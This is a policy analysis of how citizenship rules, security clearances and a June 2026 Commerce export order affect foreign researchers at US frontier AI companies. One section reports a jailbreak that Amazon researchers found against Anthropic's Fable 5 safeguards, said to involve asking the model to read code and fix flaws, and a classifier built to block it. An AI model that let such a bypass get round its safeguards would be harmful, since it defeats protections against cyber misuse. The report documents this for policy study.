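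CSET's 70% figure includes anyone who was born, went to high school or studied for a degree abroad, so it would include an American from Ohio with an Oxford doctorate. The researchers left out ambiguous cases, which lowers the count. They also said they had no information about citizenship or visas.

Most of the foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers were over 45, and CSET thinks most of them probably came to the United States before 2010, so they have had time to naturalise, even with long queues. A large share of the 70% may therefore be US citizens who could apply for a clearance. The group also doesn't represent the staff of a frontier AI company well, since only 29% worked in industry during the period.

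*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, covers a younger and broader population. It groups researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in December 2022 by the country where they earned their undergraduate degrees. Worldwide, 47% had earned theirs in China, up from 29% in 2019. Among those working at US institutions, 38% had earned theirs in China and 37% in the US, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*. About 63% of this group had therefore earned their first degree abroad.

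The sample was fairly small. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports a random selection of 186 papers with 867 authors and a margin of error of 7% for the whole conference. The margin for any subgroup is wider, so a gap of one percentage point is too small to show that Chinese graduates outnumber American ones in US laboratories.

An undergraduate degree is also a rough guide to where someone comes from. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. He grew up in China, but MacroPolo's method would count him as American because he took his degree at Berkeley. An American who went to university in Toronto would count as Canadian. MacroPolo describes 42% of the top researchers in its 2022 sample as "foreign nationals" working in another country, although it recorded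 only their degrees and employers and not their nationalities.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, tracks the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had Chinese undergraduate degrees and worked at US institutions. In late 2025, 87 of them were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdocs.

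This is strong evidence that Chinese researchers who had settled in the United States by 2019 tended to stay. It does not show what share of researchers are non-citizens, because the sample contains only people of Chinese origin. Some of the 87 have probably naturalised since 2019, but Sheehan and Zhuang did not check.

The National Foundation for American Policy (NFAP), a research group that studies immigration, has the closest figure to a count of non-citizens. VOA reported NFAP's 2023 finding that 70% of graduate students in AI-related fields at US universities come from another country, and international students are almost all non-citizens. The match with CSET's 70% is misleading because CSET's figure describes established researchers, many of whom may have naturalised, while NFAP's describes people at the start of their careers, who mostly have not.

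Other figures concern founders. NFAP's *AI and Immigrants* (2023) examined the 43 US companies on Forbes' list of 50 promising AI start-ups, and VOA reported that 42% of major AI companies had a founder who first came to the US as an international student. These figures count any company with at least one immigrant founder and do not measure the make-up of its staff.

| Source | Population | What counts as foreign | Result |
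|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, July 2023 | 217 leading researchers with US affiliations, 2010–2021 | Birth, high school or a degree abroad | At least 70% |
| MacroPolo, 2023 | Sampled NeurIPS 2022 authors at US institutions | Undergraduate degree abroad | About 63% |
| Sheehan and Zhuang, December 2025 | 100 NeurIPS 2019 authors at US institutions | Undergraduate degree in China (all 100) | 87 still at US institutions |
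| NFAP, 2023 | Graduate students in AI-related fields at US universities | Coming from another country | 70% |

There seems to be no published count of AI safety researchers by citizenship, either from fellowships such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers, or from surveys of the field. The non-citizen share could well be higher in safety work than among CSET's researchers, since the field is young and many of its members have had less time to naturalise, but this is a guess based only on age. The fellowships could easily test it, because they presumably know which participants need visas.

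### A team of 100

A rough range is still possible. The number of non-citizens on a team is the number of members born without US citizenship multiplied by the share of them who have not naturalised. If 70 people on a team of 100 were born without US citizenship and half of them have naturalised, the team has 35 non-citizens.

The naturalisation share is uncertain, but the green card queues give some idea of it. If a team's Chinese researchers had joined the queue at an even rate over the past 20 years, and each had become a citizen as soon as the nine years were up, 55% would be citizens today. For Indian researchers, who wait at least 16 years, the share would be no more than 20%. If everyone had instead joined within the past ten years, only 10% of the Chinese researchers and none of the Indian researchers would have naturalised by this route. The share would be higher for researchers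 from countries with short queues.

The table uses shares of 20%, 50% and 80%, which might suit a young team, a mixed team and a group as senior as CSET's. It also includes a lower starting figure of 50 people from abroad, because CSET's 70% counts some Americans who only studied overseas and because a company may hire more Americans than universities do.

| Team of 100 | 20% naturalised | 50% naturalised | 80% naturalised |
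|---|---|---|---|
| 50 came from abroad | 40 non-citizens | 25 non-citizens | 10 non-citizens |
| 70 came from abroad | 56 non-citizens | 35 non-citizens | 14 non-citizens |

The citizenship rule would thus exclude between 10 and 56 out of 100 people. The range is wide because data are missing, and a company could find its exact number in an afternoon by checking its personnel files. Even 10 is far more than adjudicators would turn down. In the middle case of 35 non-citizens, the other 65 could apply, and a 2% refusal rate would remove about one of them.

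A company does not need to clear all 100. It might want only its five best specialists in AI-assisted hacking to see the classified results. If it picked them purely for skill, and skill were unrelated to citizenship, the chance that all five would be citizens would be about 11% in the middle case, 46% with 14 non-citizens on the team, and below 2% with 56. Most companies would have to leave out at least one of the people they wanted, and the loss would be worst in subjects that few people understand.

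### How the national laboratories admit foreign researchers

The Department of Energy's national laboratories do some of the country's most secret research, including the design of nuclear weapons, but they also employ and host many foreign scientists on unclassified projects. According to Just Security, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 directed the department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with AI companies to secure the most advanced models. The laboratories' access rules may therefore matter to more AI researchers in future.

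The Department of Energy's current rules are in Order 142.3C, *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program*, which took its present form on 31 March 2026. A laboratory that wants to admit a non-citizen must state what information or technology the person will use, which parts of the site they will enter, and which departmental programme will benefit. Most foreign researchers provide a CV that covers every job since the age of 18, with no gaps in the past ten years. People with ties to state sponsors of terrorism or to "countries of risk" also fill in a questionnaire.

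Reviewers compare the request with a matrix of sensitive technologies, and only a US citizen may approve it. In many cases counterintelligence staff must first check government records on the person, and the department advises laboratories to allow 45 days for this. Approval lasts up to four years, or up to two if the person comes from a country on the department's sensitive list or the work is on a sensitive subject. It cannot outlast the person's immigration status.

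The department applies a stricter review when someone from a country of risk wants to work on a restricted technology. The local office must agree to pursue the request, someone must explain in writing how it would benefit the United States, and an under secretary makes the final decision after special vetting. The order does not apply to dual citizens who hold US citizenship.

Under a law that Congress passed in December 2024, citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran may enter only the public areas of Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories that handle nuclear weapons. The energy secretary or the head of the nuclear security agency can waive the ban for an individual, but must certify to Congress that doing so serves the national security interest. The order lists no exception for permanent residents.

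A citizen of a country on the sensitive list may not directly supervise a contractor's employee who has a clearance unless a senior official grants a two-year waiver. This restriction applies even though the supervisor would not see any classified material. If AI companies adopted a similar rule, a Chinese citizen who led a safety team could lose the right to manage any member who obtained a clearance.

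This system admits far more people than the clearance system does. The department approved access for roughly 3,200 Chinese nationals in fiscal 2024, before Congress closed the weapons laboratories to them. That figure covers every field the laboratories work in, so it doesn't show how many did AI research.

Some senators want to ban Chinese nationals from the laboratories. The case for a ban is that unclassified research can still be valuable to a rival, particularly in a field such as AI, where the step from open science to military use may be short. Reviewers must predict how a person will behave from only a CV, a questionnaire and government records. They may also miss pressure that the Chinese government puts on the person's relatives at home after approval.

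Opponents can reply that the weapons laboratories are already closed and that restricted technologies elsewhere get a stricter review, so a general ban would mostly remove people from work the department considers less sensitive. It would also not stop spies who are American citizens. The loss of skill could be considerable, because many top AI researchers at US institutions earned their undergraduate degrees in China.

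Sheehan and Zhuang provide evidence for both sides. Most of the Chinese researchers they traced stayed and worked in the United States, which a ban would discourage. But the ten who went to China tended to be very influential. One was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to found Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best that are free to download. He broke no rule by going home, and a review designed to catch spies would have given no grounds to stop him. Senators who worry mainly about theft could get much of what they want from better vetting, but those who want to stop Chinese companies from benefiting from American training would need a ban that extended well beyond the national laboratories.

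## The June 2026 order cutting foreign staff off from Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to foreign persons of any nationality without a licence, even if they worked for Anthropic. This restriction was much broader than a ban on Chinese nationals at the national laboratories. The order lasted 18 days. It is the nearest thing so far to a real test of excluding foreign researchers from frontier models, but an imperfect one, because Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all users, including Americans.

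### How the order worked in law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through regulations that require a company to get a licence for the particular transaction before it sends a controlled item abroad.

The regulations also cover some transfers within the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, an engineer in San Francisco who shows controlled source code to an Indian colleague on a work visa has exported it to India under this rule. Showing the code to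 a colleague with a green card would not count as an export.

BIS usually sets controls through published rules, but it can also send an "is informed" letter telling a company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. The letter to Anthropic applied worldwide. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but typically for dealings with specific customers.

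In the order, printed in News Times (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export or deemed export of the models to a foreign person "wherever located". *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

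Foreign staff would have regained access slowly through licensing. According to Just Security, each application covers one employee and includes a CV, which officials check for signs that the technology might be diverted. A safety team with 35 foreign persons would therefore need 35 applications. The employer must keep each person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. There is no public record of whether Anthropic filed any applications.

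### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for helping selected organisations find and fix security flaws in their own software.

Within days, the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. On the Friday, officials called Anthropic at 1:15 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, people briefed on the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone that night. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

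After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. He lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for "Anthropic's foreign national employees", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, so foreign staff could use Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, but not Fable. This makes some sense if officials were mainly worried about the number of users, since Mythos went to a short list of organisations and Fable to the general public.

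Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was still available only to a set of US organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed which others to admit. On 2 July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for the government's tests.

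### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI czar, defended the order more fully in a public post that *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (mjtsai, 2026) reproduced. He argued that "if those guardrails fail, then you've exposed Mythos". He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and turned to export controls only when it refused.

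Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. According to the company, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and the flaws the model found were minor and already known. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

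Anthropic later published tests in which much weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable finding. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but Amazon and the government had the report and could repeat the tests. Several officials also told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Amazon's document was misleading because OpenAI's leading model had the same abilities.

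If Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, blocking that technique denied foreign intelligence services very little. Sacks's wider argument is harder to dismiss. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and even a minor bypass shows that the safeguards on the same underlying model can fail. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, sees two theories of control behind the dispute. One bases control on whether a model adds to what adversaries can already do, and the other treats any dangerous capability as sufficient, since no one can take a capability back once it has spread. The government had not published a standard showing which theory it was using.

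Neither theory explains why the order covered Anthropic's own staff. There is a security case for restricting them, since an employee may be able to use a model without its safeguards, or even copy it, which someone with a jailbreak cannot. But the published parts of Lutnick's letter and Sacks's defence are about outside users and failing safeguards. The order covered foreign employees because its definition of a foreign person included them, and it treated British and Chinese engineers alike.

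### What happened to safety work

Anthropic has not published how many employees lost access, which teams they were on or which projects they had to stop. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reported only that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. It is also unclear whether Anthropic cut off green card holders. Its statement referred to "foreign national" employees, which in ordinary use includes them, but the letter used the legal term "foreign person", which does not.

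Safety work on the models continued during the 18 days, so some staff evidently still had access to Fable, presumably citizens and permanent residents. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

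Their foreign colleagues apparently could not help test the new classifier on Fable itself before the controls ended. Three days into the order, Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controls on staff might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. That probably happened to some extent, but public information does not show whether the repair took longer as a result. Foreign staff could still continue research on Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, because the order did not cover them.

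The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. As a foreign government body, it could not use either model again unless Anthropic obtained a licence. British officials spent the weekend after the order asking for an exemption, but Washington reportedly told them there was "zero chance" (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). The institute therefore almost certainly lost access, though neither it nor Anthropic has described any test that had to stop. The order probably also prevented a second government from assessing the jailbreak and the repair, since CAISI is the only official tester Anthropic mentions at that stage.

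The European Union was also affected. Anthropic had offered it Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but it lost the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Chatham House argued that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis.

Outside evaluators in the United States presumably lost access too, whatever their citizenship, because Anthropic had closed the models to all users. The partial relief of 26 June probably did not help them, since Anthropic described those approved as US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, which does not seem to include METR or a university laboratory.

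The British institute still had trouble getting access to models after the order ended. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 for testing before the model's launch on 1 September, although similar US organisations had access, according to a Financial Times report relayed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had not publicly explained why. It may have made its own decision, or it may have been wary of another dispute with Washington. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release at around the same time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, so not all American companies were withholding their models from it.

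### The earlier proposal to bar foreign staff

Just Security, citing the technology news site The Information, reports that even before the June order, members of the administration had suggested barring foreign employees of US AI companies from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of Executive Order 14409.

The Information also reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff the weekend after the letter. According to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), he told them the company had argued forcefully to the government that leadership in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. His message is consistent with the account of an earlier proposal, but both come from the same outlet, and no draft of the proposal is public.

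It is therefore hard to tell whether Lutnick meant to revive the idea or simply used a broad legal definition in a hurry. Officials had a model for exempting staff. *Public access delays to intelligence & the Claude Fable 5 ban* (lifearchitect, 2026) points out that the Biden administration's 2025 rule on AI model weights, which Trump's Commerce Department abandoned, included exceptions for employees. But haste seems the better explanation, because Anthropic's foreign staff were among the first people Lutnick exempted, which he would have been unlikely to do if removing them had been the main purpose.

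### How an export rule differs from a clearance rule

The June order and a clearance requirement both keep foreign researchers out, but they do so in different ways.

| | Clearance rule | June 2026 export order |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Classified information | Two commercial AI models |
| US citizens | Need vetting and a need-to-know | Free to use the models |
| Green card holders | Cannot get a clearance | Free to use the models |
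| Other non-citizens | Cannot get a clearance | Need a licence |
| Usual way in | An average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance (company staff) | A licence application for each employee |
| Ways to contest it | An individual can answer a statement of reasons | The company can negotiate or sue |

If Anthropic had been able to separate its users, a Chinese researcher with a green card and a US citizen without a clearance could both have used Mythos 5 throughout the order, though neither could see the NSA's benchmark. A British engineer on a work visa would have been barred from both. An export rule therefore excludes fewer people on any given team than a clearance rule does.

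An order like this can do more damage to foreign employees' work than a clearance requirement. Someone without a clearance misses the classified part of a project but can usually carry on with the rest. The June order covered the company's newest model, which foreign employees may have been building, testing and using every day, and it took effect within hours. But Commerce lifted it in less than three weeks, when a researcher applying for a clearance would still have been waiting for the first stage of the investigation to finish.

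An employee has less chance to object to an export order than to a clearance denial. Lutnick made no finding about any individual at Anthropic, so its foreign staff had no statement of reasons to respond to and had to rely on the company's negotiations.

The known court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a litigation-technology company with employees in Canada. The company sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

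### Whether export law covers the use of a model

Lutnick's order depended on treating access to a model as an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this as stretching laws on technology transfer to cover "mere usage". A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer. The model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, stay on the provider's servers, and the user never sees them. The legal question is whether the company has still "released" technology to that person.

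BIS's past positions suggest that it lacks power over remote access. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated the remote use of cloud software as outside export controls as long as no technology or source code was transferred, according to Mayer Brown. In a 2016 rule, it said that potential access to technology is not a release, and that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily one either. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access. Members would have had little reason to pass it if they thought the bureau already had that power.

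The best argument for Commerce is distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities this way, so it can hardly deny that access to a model can transfer some of its abilities. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, but the regulations still exclude the machine-readable version from the deemed-export rule.

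Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items. This could justify blocking dangerous answers, or even all foreign access if the safeguards could not stop them. But Lutnick's order named the models and did not identify the controlled items their answers would help make. It also applied a provision about military intelligence in listed countries to people from every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

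The critics have the stronger case for ordinary users, though no court has tested it. Their case is weaker for Anthropic staff who work with model weights. Harvard Law Review accepts that giving someone a model's weights is probably a release, and Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law. Commerce could therefore write a narrower order that covered only weights. That order wouldn't affect customers, so they would have no reason to sue, but foreign employees who study the inside of a model or retrain it to behave safely could lose access to the weights they need.

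Even without a new order, companies may have to keep employees who are Chinese nationals off certain weapons-related evaluations, including when those employees can use the model for everything else. A test of whether a model can help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack may produce controlled information, which the company then releases to whoever is running the test. According to Just Security, existing exceptions let companies share some of this information with nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. For information covered by the separate rules on military technology, US policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

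## Clearing the staff of frontier AI companies

Before a company's staff can see classified material, the company itself needs a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that it may hold or use classified information. A company can apply for an export licence for a foreign engineer at any time, but it can't apply for a facility clearance itself. Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance* cites a line in the industrial security regulation under which a company "cannot apply for its own" clearance, so someone else has to put it forward.

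### What the company needs first

The sponsor is either a government agency or a contractor that has a facility clearance. According to *Can a Company Sponsor a Security Clearance?*, there must be classified work that the government has awarded or is seeking bids for. DCSA's *FCL Orientation Handbook* (2018) says employees must need access at the level the company requests, so a company with a Secret contract cannot request Top Secret in case it is useful later.

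AI companies that sell models to the military or the intelligence agencies can rely on those contracts to justify clearances for their staff. A company that only lets the NSA test its models under Executive Order 14409 has no such contract, so it would probably need a written agreement that gives its staff a reason to see the test results. The unpublished framework of August 2026 may provide for such an agreement.

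DCSA's *FCL and FOCI Briefing* (2025) lists 11 conditions for a facility clearance. Among other things, the company must need access to classified information, be organised and located in the United States, have a record of lawful conduct and not be barred from federal contracts. The location condition affects Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. Google could obtain a clearance for an American part of its business, but not for a British subsidiary.

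The company's key managers need clearances at or above the level of the facility clearance. Cooley GO's *Facility security clearance basics* says they must have them before the company gets its own. The most important of these managers is the senior management official, usually the chief executive. The regulation on eCFR requires this person to stay fully informed about the company's classified work, take account of classified threat reports, and appoint people to run security and the insider threat programme. A founder who is not a US citizen could not fill the role.

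Officials may agree to exclude some other managers from classified information, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. This helps a company with foreign directors, but an excluded director might have to vote on whether to delay a model without hearing what the NSA told the chief executive about it.

Officials also review foreign ownership, control or influence. The company fills in a form covering topics such as foreign shareholders, foreign directors and income from abroad. According to an archived government page, *Companies in Mitigation Process*, a company is ineligible if foreign dominance over its management might harm its classified work. Frontier AI companies have raised a lot of money abroad. For example, Anthropic's investors include the sovereign wealth funds of Qatar and Singapore, and OpenAI's include MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund. Minority stakes like these don't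 necessarily prevent a clearance, but the company may have to accept conditions, such as putting classified work under government-approved directors who are US citizens.

A company whose staff read classified material only at an agency's offices needs no secure storage of its own. Before it can keep such material itself, DCSA must verify that it can store it properly, in approved containers or vaults, according to ISI Defense's *A guide to facility security clearances*. The company also needs government approval for any computer that handles the material.

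That last requirement is awkward for AI companies because frontier models run on large clusters of specialised chips that also serve ordinary customers. An engineer who typed a classified test question into a model there would be putting it on an unapproved system. The company must therefore either set up an isolated cluster or let the government run the model on government computers, where the company's engineers may have trouble finding out why a test went wrong.

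DCSA does not publish how long the process takes. ISI Defense says that the agency's handbook gives 45 days, but that several months is typical and a year is possible. Forty-five days looks optimistic for a company whose managers would also have to wait for their own clearances. Incomplete paperwork adds to the delay. Jones reports that DCSA handles 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete. A company can nominate researchers while its own case is pending, but no researcher gets access until both the researcher and the company are approved.

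### Spies, fake applicants and the case for vetting

A foreign intelligence service that copied the weights of an AI company's model would avoid the enormous cost of training it and could remove its safeguards. The service might get the weights by hacking, but it might also recruit or threaten someone who has access.

Several cases in 2026 made the danger more concrete. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times investigation and mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room and the prosecution of a Russian for stalking staff at Palantir, which makes software for the military and intelligence agencies. Before its stock market listing in November, Anthropic warned investors that people had applied for its jobs under false identities, and that foreign states and competitors could pressure staff after they joined.

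The NSA gave its own warning on 8 December, in a statement to Lotz (2026) for *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. It said foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the AI companies' "models, research, and people". Lotz connects the warning with a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia involving a suspected Chinese spy. The NSA was also responding to reports that it was holding back the companies' research, which gave it another reason to speak, but the other cases make its warning easy to believe.

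The companies have responded by hiring from the intelligence world. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and in August 2025 it put Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, in charge of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own employees, and its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Constantin also describes physical barriers, including turnstiles and "tented spaces" at OpenAI and a building for Meta's Superintelligence Lab that other Meta staff cannot enter.

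An AI company can check an applicant's identity, references and criminal record, but it cannot search the intelligence agencies' files, as government investigators can, to see whether the applicant has been meeting a foreign agent. People with clearances also have to report certain foreign contacts and travel, and they stay under continuous vetting. These are advantages for a team that handles model weights.

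Clearances would help less against some of the other threats. They would not find a listening device or stop a hacker, and an ordinary identity check should catch many fake applicants without a clearance. Some people with clearances also betray secrets. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a Top Secret clearance when he posted classified documents online.

Another problem is that clearances govern access to classified information, while the model weights that companies need to protect are commercial secrets and usually not classified. An engineer who works with weights all day may have no need for classified information and therefore no route to a clearance. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving AI developers more access to government vetting programmes, and a 2026 presidential memorandum,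 NSPM-11, provides for some help of this kind.

RAND rates such voluntary cooperation as low on security, though it also places little burden on industry. It rates legally binding security standards highest, with checks that include inspections, government attempts to break in, and protection for whistleblowers. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) likewise argue that the government should treat the companies' security as its own responsibility. A government could accept that argument and still provide much of that security through inspections and limits on access, which apply to foreign and American staff alike.

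### What the companies have said about cleared staff

There seems to be no published count of cleared staff at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but the companies need some for their government business. Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for classified work, in June 2025. Google serves government customers through a separate subsidiary, Google Public Sector.

OpenAI has been the most explicit about safety staff. When it announced an agreement in February 2026 to supply models for the Department of War's classified networks, it said that cleared engineers would help the department and cleared safety and alignment researchers would also be involved. Involving these researchers is sensible because a model may behave differently on classified tasks than in the company's own tests, and uncleared researchers have no way of seeing that. OpenAI did not say how many researchers would be involved,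 and the number matters because two people could investigate a complaint but could hardly monitor a large deployment.

In its March 2025 recommendations for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Anthropic asked the government to expedite security clearances for people in the AI industry so that companies and intelligence agencies could work together more easily. The request came before both the classified benchmark and the cryptography dispute.

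Companies can partly shorten the process by hiring former intelligence officers, because an agency can often reinstate a recently lapsed clearance without starting again. But the hires Constantin describes work mainly in security. They may be well suited to discussing a spy with the FBI, but few could judge whether the NSA had tested a model properly. For that, a company needs to clear the researchers who built or studied the model.

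### A cleared minority

Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and eight of them have clearances. The NSA tells two of the eight that a new model can break into a certain kind of industrial control system by combining several flaws. The two advise the company to delay the release and retrain the model. The other 98 hear about the delay but not the reason for it.

The six other cleared researchers have no need-to-know, so the two cannot consult them either. If a colleague objects that the delay is unnecessary, the two may have a complete answer but be unable to give it. If the NSA made a mistake, the person most likely to notice it may be among the 98 without access to the information.

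The retraining could also suffer, because researchers who do not know which attack worried the NSA might train the model to refuse a broad range of security questions, including harmless ones, and still leave it able to help with that attack. They would also find it hard to tell whether the model had lost the ability or had only stopped showing it in their own tests. The two cleared researchers could check the result against the classified findings, but every new version would have to wait for them.

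VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models and that the NSA examines models more closely than the public knows. He does not name the models or the companies. If he is right, some employees have presumably seen a model they worked on held back for reasons their managers could not fully explain.

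AI companies already keep secrets from their own staff, as Meta's closed building shows, so keeping classified information from uncleared employees would not be entirely new. But a chief executive can share a trade secret with a skeptical colleague to settle an argument, whereas sharing classified information with a colleague who lacks a clearance is a crime.

Managers also have a reason to choose staff who are easy to clear. Over time, those people may receive the most important projects and the promotions that follow, even if nobody intended it.

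US employers generally may not reject citizens, permanent residents or refugees because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A company could therefore restrict a classified project to citizens, but it would take a legal risk by turning permanent residents away from ordinary safety work because that work might be classified one day. Researchers on temporary work visas do not have the same protection. The law may do little about a manager who quietly prefers citizens, since those rejected would struggle to prove it.

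These effects follow from the rules, but no study has measured them at an AI company, and their size depends on how much safety work becomes classified. Cryptography is the first subject for which the government has reportedly considered extending clearances to the companies' own research.

### The cryptography pause

Cryptography protects payments, passwords and private messages with mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. RSA, for example, depends on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product alone. A new method for solving such a problem can weaken every system that relies on it, and replacing those systems usually takes years.

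In 2026 AI models became good enough at mathematics to make this a practical concern. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken widely used encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The private talks had been going on since the summer.

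Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them dated Anthropic's pause to October, and Google's work came to a near standstill in November. The story describes OpenAI's pause only as recent. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, cites The New York Times as reporting that the NSA wanted any remaining work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

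On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods based on different mathematics and designed to withstand quantum computers. The price of bitcoin fell sharply, and Google and Mozilla sped up their own plans.

Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement confirming that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings, were keeping their methods secret, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

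In the statement, the companies defended the research but did not mention a pause or clearances. They argued that testing a model's cryptographic abilities before release shows what it can do and gives defenders time to act. Such testing is ordinary safety work, and if a pause covers it as well as the search for new attacks, a company could release a model without knowing how well it can break codes. It is unclear where the companies have drawn the line between the two.

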